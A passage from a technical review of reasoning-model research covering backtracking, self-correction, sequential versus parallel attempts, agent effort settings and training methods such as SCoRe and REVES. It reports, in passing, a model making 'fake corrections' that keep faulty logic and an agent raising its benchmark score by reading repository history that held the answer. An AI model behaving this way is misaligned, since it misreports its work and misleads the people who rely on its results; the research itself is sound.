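Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, counted much smaller acts of reconsideration. They sampled 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025. The same model, with its thinking mode off, then scored every line from 0 to 100 for backtracking, which includes retracting a conclusion, redoing a derivation or abandoning an approach. With the threshold for a backtrack set at 20 to 40, at least 93% of correct traces and nearly all wrong ones contained one. The 6.3% reported above is lower partly because the models differ, but mostly because it includes only announced changes of strategy, while these figures include any local retraction.

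Backtracks followed different patterns in correct and wrong traces. The ranges below are for AIME 2024 and cover the three thresholds from 20 to 40. A cluster is two or more backtracks with gaps of at most 500 words between them.

| AIME 2024 | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Median position of the first backtrack | about 2,000 words | about 3,000 words |
| Lines in the last twentieth that backtrack | 4–5% | 21–25% |
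| Clusters per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 |
| Share of backtracks that fall in a cluster | 70–73% | 92–93% |

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi suggest that an isolated early backtrack is part of healthy reasoning, while repeated late backtracks indicate that the model is no longer making progress. They found the same overall pattern in 11 other combinations of model and dataset.

Wrong traces are also longer, which gives them more room for backtracks. Measuring position as a share of the whole trace corrects for length but not for difficulty, because most wrong traces still come from hard problems. The comparison is especially uneven in the last twentieth of the trace, since a model that has settled on an answer usually spends its last lines confirming it. Length alone also predicted correctness well. Keeping only responses of up to 12,000 words raised accuracy among the remaining AIME 2024 traces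 from 73.2% to 80.6%. A filter based on clusters beat fixed length limits between 2,000 and 8,000 words, so the clusters provide some information beyond length, at least early in a trace.

The labels are another weak point. Qwen3-8B scored its own traces, so it may repeat errors of judgment it made when writing them. In the "Wait" and "Next" experiment by Kou and colleagues, an automated judge missed most of the revisions that human experts had marked.

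### After the first answer

Models often keep reasoning after they state an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how this later reasoning affects the answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line that stated a possible answer, and a program graded each answer. Over 90% of the passages between successive answers left the answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

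That 2% understates how often models correct themselves, because most of these passages follow an answer that is already right. Comparing first and final answers is a better measure. The token counts below are averages over all five benchmarks.

| Model | AIME 2024, first → final | MATH-500, first → final | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.6% → 90.0% | 95.2% → 98.4% | 7,189 | 3,114 |
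| Magistral-Small | 83.8% → 84.2% | 94.0% → 97.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% → 82.1% | 92.2% → 97.4% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4% → 78.5% | 90.9% → 93.9% | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% → 52.1% | 85.2% → 90.8% | 5,061 | 894 |

On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's error rate fell from 7.8% for its first answers to 2.6% for its final ones, so at least two-thirds of its wrong first answers ended up right. On AIME 2024, the rate only fell from 18.3% to 17.9%. Later reasoning seems to correct slips on problems the model can solve, but helps little on problems that are hard for it. The models also tended to reconsider more on easier problems, where it was least needed. Qwen3-8B stated an answer about seven times per trace on MATH-500 and about four times on AIME.

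Mislabelled answers could account for part of these gains. Human annotators accepted 94% of the answers that the labelling model had marked, so the error rate is about as large as the gains on MATH-500. If the labelling model marks an intermediate result as an answer, the correct answer that follows looks like a repair. When a small detector stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, the model's score fell by 3.8 points on average, close to the 3.5 that the labels imply. On AIME 2024, however, it fell by 4.2 points instead of the 0.4 implied by the table, perhaps because the detector sometimes made the same mistake and stopped the model before it had a real answer.

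Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on traces cut off after the correct answer had appeared once, twice, and so on up to six times, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Training on the longest traces raised average accuracy by 4 points compared with training on the shortest. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. Adding more examples of successful correction to the training data didn't help. The models went directly from a wrong answer to a right one about 4% to 6% of the time, regardless of the proportion of these examples.

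Models show similar repetition in other subjects. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examined three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. In 84% to 89% of the traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer five to nine times on average.

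Neither study counts corrections made before the first answer. If a model writes 7 × 12 = 74 in the pencil problem, notices the slip and then gives 69 as its first answer, both studies record only a correct first answer. The results therefore apply to rechecking a finished answer, which is also the point at which budget forcing adds "Wait".

### Errors that lead to more errors

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, argue that later solutions are often worse than the first. They compared the first complete solution in a trace with the ones after it, leaving out cases where both were right. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, 79.1% of the remaining cases were wrong both times, 15.5% went from right to wrong, and 5.4% went from wrong to right.

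The paper treats figures like the 15.5% as the chance that later solutions mislead the model, but the omitted cases make that chance look too high. If the first and later solutions were both right on 60 of 100 problems, about 6 of the other 40 would have gone from right to wrong. The model would then have spoiled 6 of 66 right answers, or 9%. It would still have turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, whereas Kang and colleagues found that the same model's accuracy on the same exam rose from 67.9% to 70.8% after its first answer. The studies divide traces differently, and a model can restate an answer without writing another solution, or write a faulty second solution and then return to its first answer.

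"FoE" stands for "forest of errors", in which each tree shows how one mistake led to others. In the pencil problem, 7 × 12 = 74 is a root error and the answer 59 is its child. Jiang and colleagues had one language model find the errors in each trace and another score how likely each was to have caused a later one. An error with no likely cause became the root of a new tree. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's first solutions averaged 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors each, and later solutions averaged 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors each. Correcting a child error did not stop its parent from causing new ones, but correcting the root slowed the growth of the whole tree. This fits Wolf and colleagues' theoretical result that after criticism of a late step, the original mistake can still cause others.

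On MATH-500, the average error counts imply about 22 errors in a first solution, yet the model answers 96% of those problems correctly, so the error labels probably include many tentative or harmless statements. Models may also write more alternative solutions when a problem is hard, which would raise the error count for later solutions even if no errors carried over from one solution to the next.

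A further intervention experiment gives better evidence of anchoring. The researchers told Qwen3-8B at various points in its reasoning that it had made an error early in the trace. When told during the first solution, it properly corrected the error 67% of the time. When told during later solutions, it refused 31% of the time and made what the researchers call a fake correction 64% of the time, changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic, which leaves about 5% real corrections. The model was much less likely to correct an error it had been told about once it had built a complete solution on it.

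### The sentences that steer a trace

Comparing finished traces can't show what a particular reconsideration caused, but resampling can. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, chose ten problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. This removes the usual link between hard problems and wrong answers. For every sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They kept the alternative continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning and compared the final answers:

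$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(\text{answer}\mid \text{a different sentence})\,\|\,p(\text{answer}\mid S_i)\,\right]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If a sentence raises the chance of the right answer from 30% to 80%, and there is only one wrong answer, its importance is 0.58. A sentence that lowers the chance from 80% to 30% scores 0.53, so the measure captures influence in either direction.

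Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including backtracking, had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first assumed that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. Its chance of success fell over sentences 6 to 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal instead. The conversion gave 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits. Because the two answers conflicted, the model rechecked its arithmetic and worked out that the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. As in the raspberry example, the model corrected its error by returning to the question and using a different method.

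This is good evidence that an unprompted change of course can rescue a failing trace, but it comes from one model and 20 traces, and Bogdan and colleagues say they did not formally examine error correction. The method can also miss important ideas. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up study, a model often brings back the content of a removed sentence later in the trace, which makes the sentence appear unimportant even if the answer depends on its content. The follow-up therefore also measures the effect of keeping that content out of the entire trace.

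Some written checks have almost no effect on the answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in a reasoning step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the two effects. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B had an average effect of no more than half a percentage point. In one example, the model's reasoning included a correct check, but the model followed the altered earlier numbers to a wrong answer.

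These percentages probably overstate how much of a trace has no effect on the answer. The method makes the model answer immediately after the step, so it can miss the effect of a plan that matters only through the calculations it leads to. When Bogdan and colleagues forced immediate answers in the binary problem, accuracy was zero and the importance of sentence 13 didn't show. A small change to a number is also a weak test of a step that contains no calculation.

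### Doubt in the model's internal state

Researchers can avoid relying on a trace's wording by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers called probes to predict from these numbers which option a model would finally choose on a multiple-choice question. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. These traces read like deliberation, although the answer was already predictable at the start.

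Those confident traces contained 2.0 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. Expressions of doubt therefore carry information about the model's internal state. But a difference of about two to one doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that such moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in belief.

It was less clear whether models reconsidered before or after the probe's prediction jumped. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider soon after a jump as at other times, but this was not true on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "wait" tended to come before the jump. The patterns also changed with the size of the window and the minimum size of jump counted. So a "wait" in the text may follow a change of belief, lead to one or occur without one.

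A model can also change its leading answer without writing anything, and a search for cue words would miss the change. Latent reasoning models work through a problem in internal states instead of written text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) decoded such a model's leading answer at each step and found that it sometimes switched from one option to another. The new option was correct in 52% of these switches.

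Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues changed a model's internal state to see whether confidence affects backtracking. Each time a model proposed an answer, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They used the average difference in activations between high and low ratings as a direction, as Tsui did for errors. Adding that direction after an answer in the middle of a trace shortened the remaining reasoning by about 1,300 tokens on average and removed about four repeated answers, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting it added about 2,500 tokens and five repeated answers.

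This shows that the direction can control whether a model reconsiders, but not that models normally use it that way, as the researchers acknowledge. In one of the three models, activations along this direction did not correlate with whether the model stopped at an answer. Some traces also ended with the model settling for an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem. When the researchers raised confidence from the start, Olmo 3 32B's score on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. The drop is only six of 120 attempts, but it fits their suggestion that some early doubts are useful.

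A model may doubt an answer without being able to fix it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to check and then redo its answers to short factual questions, without any reasoning trace. The model approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers read its activations just after the answer, before the instruction to check it. They used these activations to predict which wrong answers the model would reject, and scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best prediction from the model's stated confidence and other outward signs scored 0.72. When they predicted whether a changed answer would be right, the activations gave a score of only 0.61, and the outward signs did no better than chance.

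## One long attempt against several independent ones at equal cost

Revision can fix more answers than it spoils and still be a poor use of computation, because new attempts might improve accuracy more with the same budget. Comparing the two requires a common measure of the resources they use, and the choice of measure can change which one performs better.

### What "equal cost" can mean

Suppose a model makes six attempts at a problem and writes 4,000 tokens each time. In the sequential version, each attempt is a new call whose prompt includes all earlier attempts. The table uses prices of $1.20 per million tokens written and $0.30 per million read, which *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive reasoning model.

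| | Six attempts in sequence | Six independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Tokens of earlier attempts reread | 60,000 | 0 |
| Tokens the user has to wait for | 24,000 | about 4,000 |
| Price, leaving out the question | 4.7 cents | 2.9 cents |

The sequence of revisions and the independent attempts generate the same number of tokens, but the sequence costs about 60% more and takes about six times as long. Discounts for text the provider has already processed narrow the price gap, and a single unbroken trace avoids the charge for rereading. Independent attempts also cost more if a model has to read them all to choose an answer, while a majority vote adds almost nothing to the price.

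A method that uses fewer tokens can still take longer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested a later version of s1-32B on MATH-500. Budget forcing needed fewer tokens than majority voting to reach a given accuracy, but voting could reach it 1.6 times faster.

### A model trained to revise

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early comparison in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using Google's PaLM 2 on competition mathematics. Asking a model to correct its own reasoning had achieved little, so they trained one to do it. Each training example put up to four wrong answers before a right one. They favoured wrong answers that resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to edit its mistakes instead of ignoring them and starting again.

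The trained model grew gradually more accurate over long chains of revisions, but it also turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. Snell and colleagues therefore used a vote or a verifier (a separate model trained to score answers) to choose from all the answers in the chain, instead of taking the last one. With either method, a chain of revisions was slightly more accurate than the same number of independent answers from the same model.

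The best mix of revisions and independent attempts depended on question difficulty. With a budget of 128 answers, one long chain of revisions worked best on easier questions, while several shorter chains worked best on harder ones. The proposed explanation is that revision improves an answer that is already on the right track, while independent attempts can try different approaches. Choosing the mix by difficulty matched the performance of ordinary sampling with a verifier while using as few as a quarter as many answers, for example 64 instead of 256. On the hardest questions, extra computation of any kind helped very little.

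That saving excludes the compute used to sort the questions by difficulty, as they acknowledge. For the sorting, they sampled 2,048 answers to each question, eight times the larger of those two budgets. They also measured compute by the number of answers generated, which leaves out the compute used to reread up to four earlier answers at every revision.

### The Sequential Edge and its token cap

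In November 2025, *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) made a much stronger claim for revision, this time without special training. It tested five open-weight models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, with three, six or nine attempts per question. In the sequential version, the model received its earlier reasoning and a prompt that began with "Wait" and asked it to continue and look for gaps or errors. Sequential scaling beat independent attempts in 43 of the 45 settings, tied in one and lost by half a point in the other.

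The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones. The table's last column lists the scores that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published for the same model and for Kimi K2.

| Model and test | Six independent attempts | Six in sequence | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 76.7% | 70.3% |
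| Qwen3-235B, GPQA | 68.2% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| Kimi K2, AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2, GPQA | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.1% |

The vote among six attempts scored 40 points below Qwen3-235B's published result here, although a vote should rarely do worse than a single attempt. This is probably because Sharma and Chopra capped every attempt at 4,096 tokens, while Qwen recommends allowing 16,384. An attempt that reaches the cap in the middle of a solution has no answer, and they left unreadable answers out of the vote. Each independent attempt started over and ran into the same cap. In a chain, the next attempt could continue the unfinished work, so the model had up to 24,576 tokens for one solution by the sixth attempt.

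The sequential result is only 6.4 points above the published score, or about two AIME problems. Most of the 46.7-point gap therefore seems to come from the model being able to finish its solutions, which is a real benefit of longer reasoning but has little to do with correcting mistakes. Qwen3-235B's sequential score on AIME 2025 also rose from 50.0% with three attempts to 76.7% with six, as expected if many solutions needed more than 12,000 tokens.

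The cap explains less of Kimi K2's result. Its independent attempts scored only 6 points below the published figure on AIME 2025, and its sequential attempts scored 14 points above it. That might be a real gain from revision, but it amounts to four problems. On GPQA with six attempts, four of the five models gained 3 points or less.

Some of the sequential scores are also inconsistent. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024 with six attempts, the main results list a sequential score of 66.7%. But a second table compares seven ways of combining the answers in a chain, and none scores above 56.7%, which is also the score for the independent attempts. The budget counts only the tokens each method was allowed to write, so it leaves out up to 61,440 tokens of rereading in a chain of six.

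*Scaling over Scaling* (2025) found the opposite with reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, where parallel scaling beat sequential scaling on every benchmark at the same budget. On AIME 2024, 32 parallel attempts raised the smaller model's score from 30.0% to 53.3%, while sequential scaling left it at 30.0%. Ghosal and colleagues also found an advantage for voting when they forced small models to continue. A fair rerun of *The Sequential Edge* would give each independent attempt enough tokens to finish, and give the sequential chain the same total.

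### Charging for every call

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem of short caps by allowing 131,072 tokens for a single attempt in mathematics and programming, 32 times the cap in *The Sequential Edge*. They counted the dollar cost of every call, including calls that criticise answers or choose between them. Their revision method is one round of Self-Refine, which keeps the first answer if the model finds no fault with it. The table shows results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 hard mathematics problems, with one attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison.

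| Method | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 46 | $0.051 |
| Two attempts, keeping the first if they disagree | 47 | $0.098 |
| One attempt, then criticism and revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Three attempts and a majority vote | 50 | $0.144 |
| Three attempts, with the model choosing one | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 57 | $0.103 |

Revision and the last of the Flash methods, which used independent attempts, had the same upper limit of four times the allowance for one attempt. Under that limit, independent attempts solved four more problems than revision, but revision cost little more than half as much because the model often stopped early. At nearly equal cost, revision solved one more problem than two independent attempts did. Two attempts are the weakest form of parallel scaling, however, because a majority vote cannot settle a disagreement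 between two answers.

These differences are too small to show which method is better. Yang and colleagues ran each method once per problem, and even the rise from 46 to 52 isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The individual answers are more informative. Flash gained two problems through revision, one by repairing an answer and the other by replacing an empty one. Qwen3-Next, the only other model whose context window had room for the revision test, repaired no answers and spoiled one that had been right.

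In programming, the method of choosing among attempts mattered more than the number of attempts. Each task came with a few public examples of correct input and output. Keeping whichever of two attempts passed more examples gained 31 right answers across five models and lost none. When a model instead chose among three attempts, accuracy fell by an average of 8.6 points compared with one attempt, largely because the model often failed to return a usable choice. Keeping the first attempt in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points. Using the public examples to choose among the same three attempts raised accuracy by 6.8 points, with less compute.

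The comparison with Opus shows the risk of choosing a method by its gain alone. On these mathematics problems, one attempt by Opus solved more than any use of Flash, and at DeepSeek's peak prices it cost less than a vote among three Flash attempts. At off-peak prices, which are about half as high, the vote is cheaper.

### Eight tries by a small model

With good tests, multiple attempts can make up for a model's smaller size. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared eight parallel attempts by a 7-billion-parameter coding model with a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The study used visible tests to choose among the eight attempts and separate hidden tests to grade the result.

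| Benchmark | 7B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt | Speed of the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0 times faster |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2 times faster |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9 times faster |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3 times faster |

Parallel attempts share each fetch of the model's parameters from memory, as ParaThinker's traces do, so eight take much less than eight times as long as one. Galanti and colleagues estimate the time for one step, in which each of $B$ parallel attempts gains a token, as

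$$\tau(B)=\frac{bP}{\beta}\max\left(1,\frac{B}{B_*}\right),\qquad B_*=\frac{bF}{2\beta}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $b$ the number of bytes per parameter, $\beta$ the memory bandwidth and $F$ the speed of calculation. Running up to $B_*$ attempts in parallel takes almost no longer than running one. For an Nvidia H100 with parameters stored in 16 bits, $B_*$ is about 295. Actual hardware does somewhat worse, and on MBPP+ eight attempts took 1.73 times as long as one. A chain of eight revisions of similar length would take about eight times as long as one attempt. The advantage of parallel attempts shrinks on a busy server, where other users' requests already fill the spare capacity.

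The experiment doesn't test the small model on one long attempt with the same budget, so it doesn't measure revision. The results also depend on the tests. When a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model had to write its own tests, 50 attempts scored 53.5% on BigCodeBench, compared with 67.9% with the visible tests. Many correct and incorrect programs behaved identically on the tests it wrote. On LiveCodeBench, even 500 attempts included no correct program for 57% of the tasks, so no selection method could solve those tasks.

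### Higher reasoning effort in agents

Many developers now offer a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. Raising it can lengthen the work of an agent, which uses tools over many steps. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that on τ²-bench, an agent at higher effort used more tokens in about the same number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, it used more tokens and took more turns.

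More effort doesn't reliably improve results. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), higher effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Newer models do better in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), where five of six gained 2.7 to 5.7 points with higher effort. The sixth, Kimi K3.1 Pro, lost 3.7 points. Its pass rate fell from 52% to 27% on tasks that required it to notice a problem nobody had assigned. It wrote 26% more tokens but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the shared workspace where it could have found the problem.

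Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort levels task by task for eight models. When they raised GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before. However, they ran each agent task only once. In a further test with four runs, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance, so they don't show that longer reasoning makes answers worse.

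The increase in cost is much clearer. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6-sol's average cost for such tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software repairs, rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Input tokens accounted for nearly half of the increase, because the agent made about twice as many calls and reread a growing history each time.

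Part of the apparent benefit of higher effort on that benchmark came from finding the solution in the files instead of working it out. The original files included a history that could contain the correct repair, and GPT-5.6-sol read it in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

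They recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an outside check rejects the result. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest effort. With a perfect check, some gain in accuracy is almost guaranteed because a task counts as solved if either run solves it, and two high-effort runs would have the same advantage. The saving is the more useful result, but it also depends on a reliable check.

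Frequent self-review clearly hurt performance in one of Yang and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 of 160 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, when it worked without reviews. When it reviewed its work after every two turns, it completed 55, gaining 11 tasks it had failed without reviews and losing 34 it had completed. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) similarly concludes that an agent needs to know when to revise.

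In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) forced agents to keep working. Accuracy usually rose for a while, then levelled off or fell. Running the agents four times independently instead of once raised the share of tasks with at least one success by about half, but the models often failed to pick the successful run.

### Dividing a budget between sessions

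*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of one long session with several shorter ones. The researchers gave coding agents up to 100 million tokens per task, including reread input, on open-ended problems where a program scores every submission. Because the scores use different scales, they compared submissions in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of $\Delta$ points gives a win probability of $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$.

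Independent sampling has a simple growth rate on this scale. If one side makes $n$ attempts and the other $m$, every attempt is equally likely to be the best of all, so the first side wins with probability $n/(n+m)$. That corresponds to a lead of

$$\Delta=400\log_{10}\frac{n}{m}$$

Ten times as many attempts therefore gain 400 points. Early in a session, when they could build on their own work, several agents improved faster than this, but all of them eventually fell below that rate. After that, starting a new session is a better use of tokens than continuing the old one. On a problem about packing shapes, three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones, which correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. The strongest human contestants on similar tasks kept improving for days, so the slowdown probably comes from how agents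 use their history rather than from the problems.

The best number of attempts can lie between one long attempt and many short ones. Suppose an attempt succeeds 5% of the time with 4,000 tokens, 30% with 8,000 and 60% with 24,000, and a perfect check picks out any success. With 24,000 tokens in total, six short attempts succeed 26% of the time, three medium ones 66% and one long one 60%. Without a check, the three medium attempts could easily lose their advantage.

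### When each step needs the last

One long attempt is necessary when a solution can't fit into a shorter one, or when each step needs the result of the one before. Examples include keeping a running total over many turns, writing a proof that uses an earlier lemma, making a repair that depends on the latest test results, and working in an app where actions can't be undone. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), an agent had to complete five tool-use tasks in a row. In a harder version with what the paper calls drift, higher effort raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2 completed episodes out of 20 to 18, with almost no change in token use. Several runs that each failed partway through could not have replaced one complete run.

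Independent attempts help more when each has room to finish, the answers are short enough to compare, and mistakes differ between attempts. School arithmetic and many competition problems meet these conditions once the token limit is high enough. In the pencil problem, for example, a vote among five attempts could discard two different mistakes. ParaThinker's gain over voting suggests that reading several finished attempts can sometimes help more than counting their answers.

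Majority voting needs only a few attempts on most questions. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, measured the smallest number of attempts that gave the best accuracy on each question. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, that number averaged 9% of the number needed for the best score on the whole test. On some questions, accuracy fell towards zero as they added attempts, because the model's most common answer was wrong.

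## Tests of remedies: training, restarts and shorter context

Researchers have tried to reduce the effect of early mistakes by training models to revise, by restarting their reasoning from an earlier point, and by limiting how much old reasoning stays in the context. Most of these methods raised accuracy in their developers' tests, but the gains often shrink when the program has no answer key or when the method is compared with fresh attempts that use the same amount of computation.

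### Why imitating corrections failed

One way to teach self-correction is to train a model to imitate successful corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. They had the model solve a problem, then told it to correct any error and rewrite the solution. One training set contained the model's own successful corrections, and another contained artificial corrections made by pairing a wrong answer with a right one. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave a correct answer unchanged. SCoRe, in the table below, is the method they developed instead. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

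| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Real corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Real corrections and right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Artificial corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Artificial corrections and right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
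| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues found two reasons for the failure. Training changed the mistakes the model made, so the examples no longer matched them. As training went on, the model corrected more of the errors in a fixed set of old answers but fewer of its own. The model also tended to give its best answer first and then hardly edit it. In the fifth row, revision didn't change the outcome of any problem.

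Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer had the same result. On the training problems, a model gets the same reward for giving a correct first answer and repeating it as for correcting a mistake, and repeating is easier to learn.

SCoRe makes repetition less attractive in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model, so it can earn more only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

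$$b=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Correcting a wrong answer adds $\alpha$ to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts $\alpha$, and repeating an answer adds no bonus.

The result was a gain of 4.4 percentage points, the first clear gain from self-correction without outside feedback on these problems. The paper's headline figure of 15.6 points is the difference between this gain and the original model's loss of 11.2 points. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The original model's loss depended on the prompt, and was only 1.0 point with the prompts from Self-Refine.

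A version trained to give a single answer scored 61.8%. SCoRe's second answer scored 2.6 points higher but took roughly twice the compute. The trained revisions also raised accuracy more than extra independent solutions did when both used the same compute. A vote among 32 independent solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote among 16 solutions, each revised once, raised it by 10.5.

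A model trained with SCoRe corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and changed 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If those rates held in later rounds of revision, accuracy would approach 86%. However, Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one revision and warn that later rounds may be less effective.

A programming test shows how much it matters whose mistakes a model learns from. Another Gemini model repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs by PaLM 2 after training on artificial corrections, and 60.6% after training with SCoRe. But when the two versions revised their own programs on a different benchmark, the score fell by 1.8 points for the version trained on artificial corrections and rose by 12.2 points for the SCoRe version.

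### Learning from near misses

Longer chains of revisions raise another problem for training. If a model gives two wrong answers and then a right one, reinforcement learning on the whole chain gives all three the same credit. *REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by turning the answers in successful chains into separate training prompts. The program keeps the chains in which the model began with a wrong answer and reached a right one through revision. It then makes two prompts from each answer, one for revising the answer and one for judging whether it is correct. The model trains on these prompts together with the original problems. The program collects new chains in each pass through the data so that the mistakes match those the model currently makes.

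REVES worked well in programming, where the model could run public tests after each attempt and read the errors. With up to 32 attempts on LiveCodeBench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 29.5% of problems after REVES training, compared with 23.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 25.5% after training on whole chains. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did better by choosing among independent attempts (27.8%) than by revising. The REVES model did about equally well either way, with 29.3% for independent attempts, so the training removed the disadvantage of revision on this benchmark but did not give it a clear advantage.

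The results in mathematics depend much more on the answer key. The table compares the two kinds of training for the same Qwen model, first with one answer and then with up to four. In the third column, the program stopped at the first right answer and otherwise told the model its answer was incorrect. In the last column, it used the model's confidence to decide when to stop.

| Test and training | One answer | Up to four, with answer key | Up to four, with confidence |
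|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, ordinary | 17.9% | 21.4% | 18.7% |
| AIME 2024, REVES | 14.9% | 25.9% | 19.6% |
| AIME 2025, ordinary | 10.4% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| AIME 2025, REVES | 9.3% | 22.3% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500, ordinary | 76.1% | 79.4% | 78.6% |
| MATH-500, REVES | 76.8% | 85.6% | 76.2% |

REVES leads by 4.5 to 8.9 points with the answer key. Without it, REVES leads by 0.9 points on AIME 2024 and 2.6 on AIME 2025, but trails by 2.4 on MATH-500.

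Some of REVES's gain with the answer key could come from more varied answers, as with random guessing on multiple-choice questions. A proof in the same paper compares a model that always gives the same answer with one that picks at random. With ten possible answers, both are right 10% of the time on a single try, but with four tries and an answer key, the random model succeeds 34% of the time.
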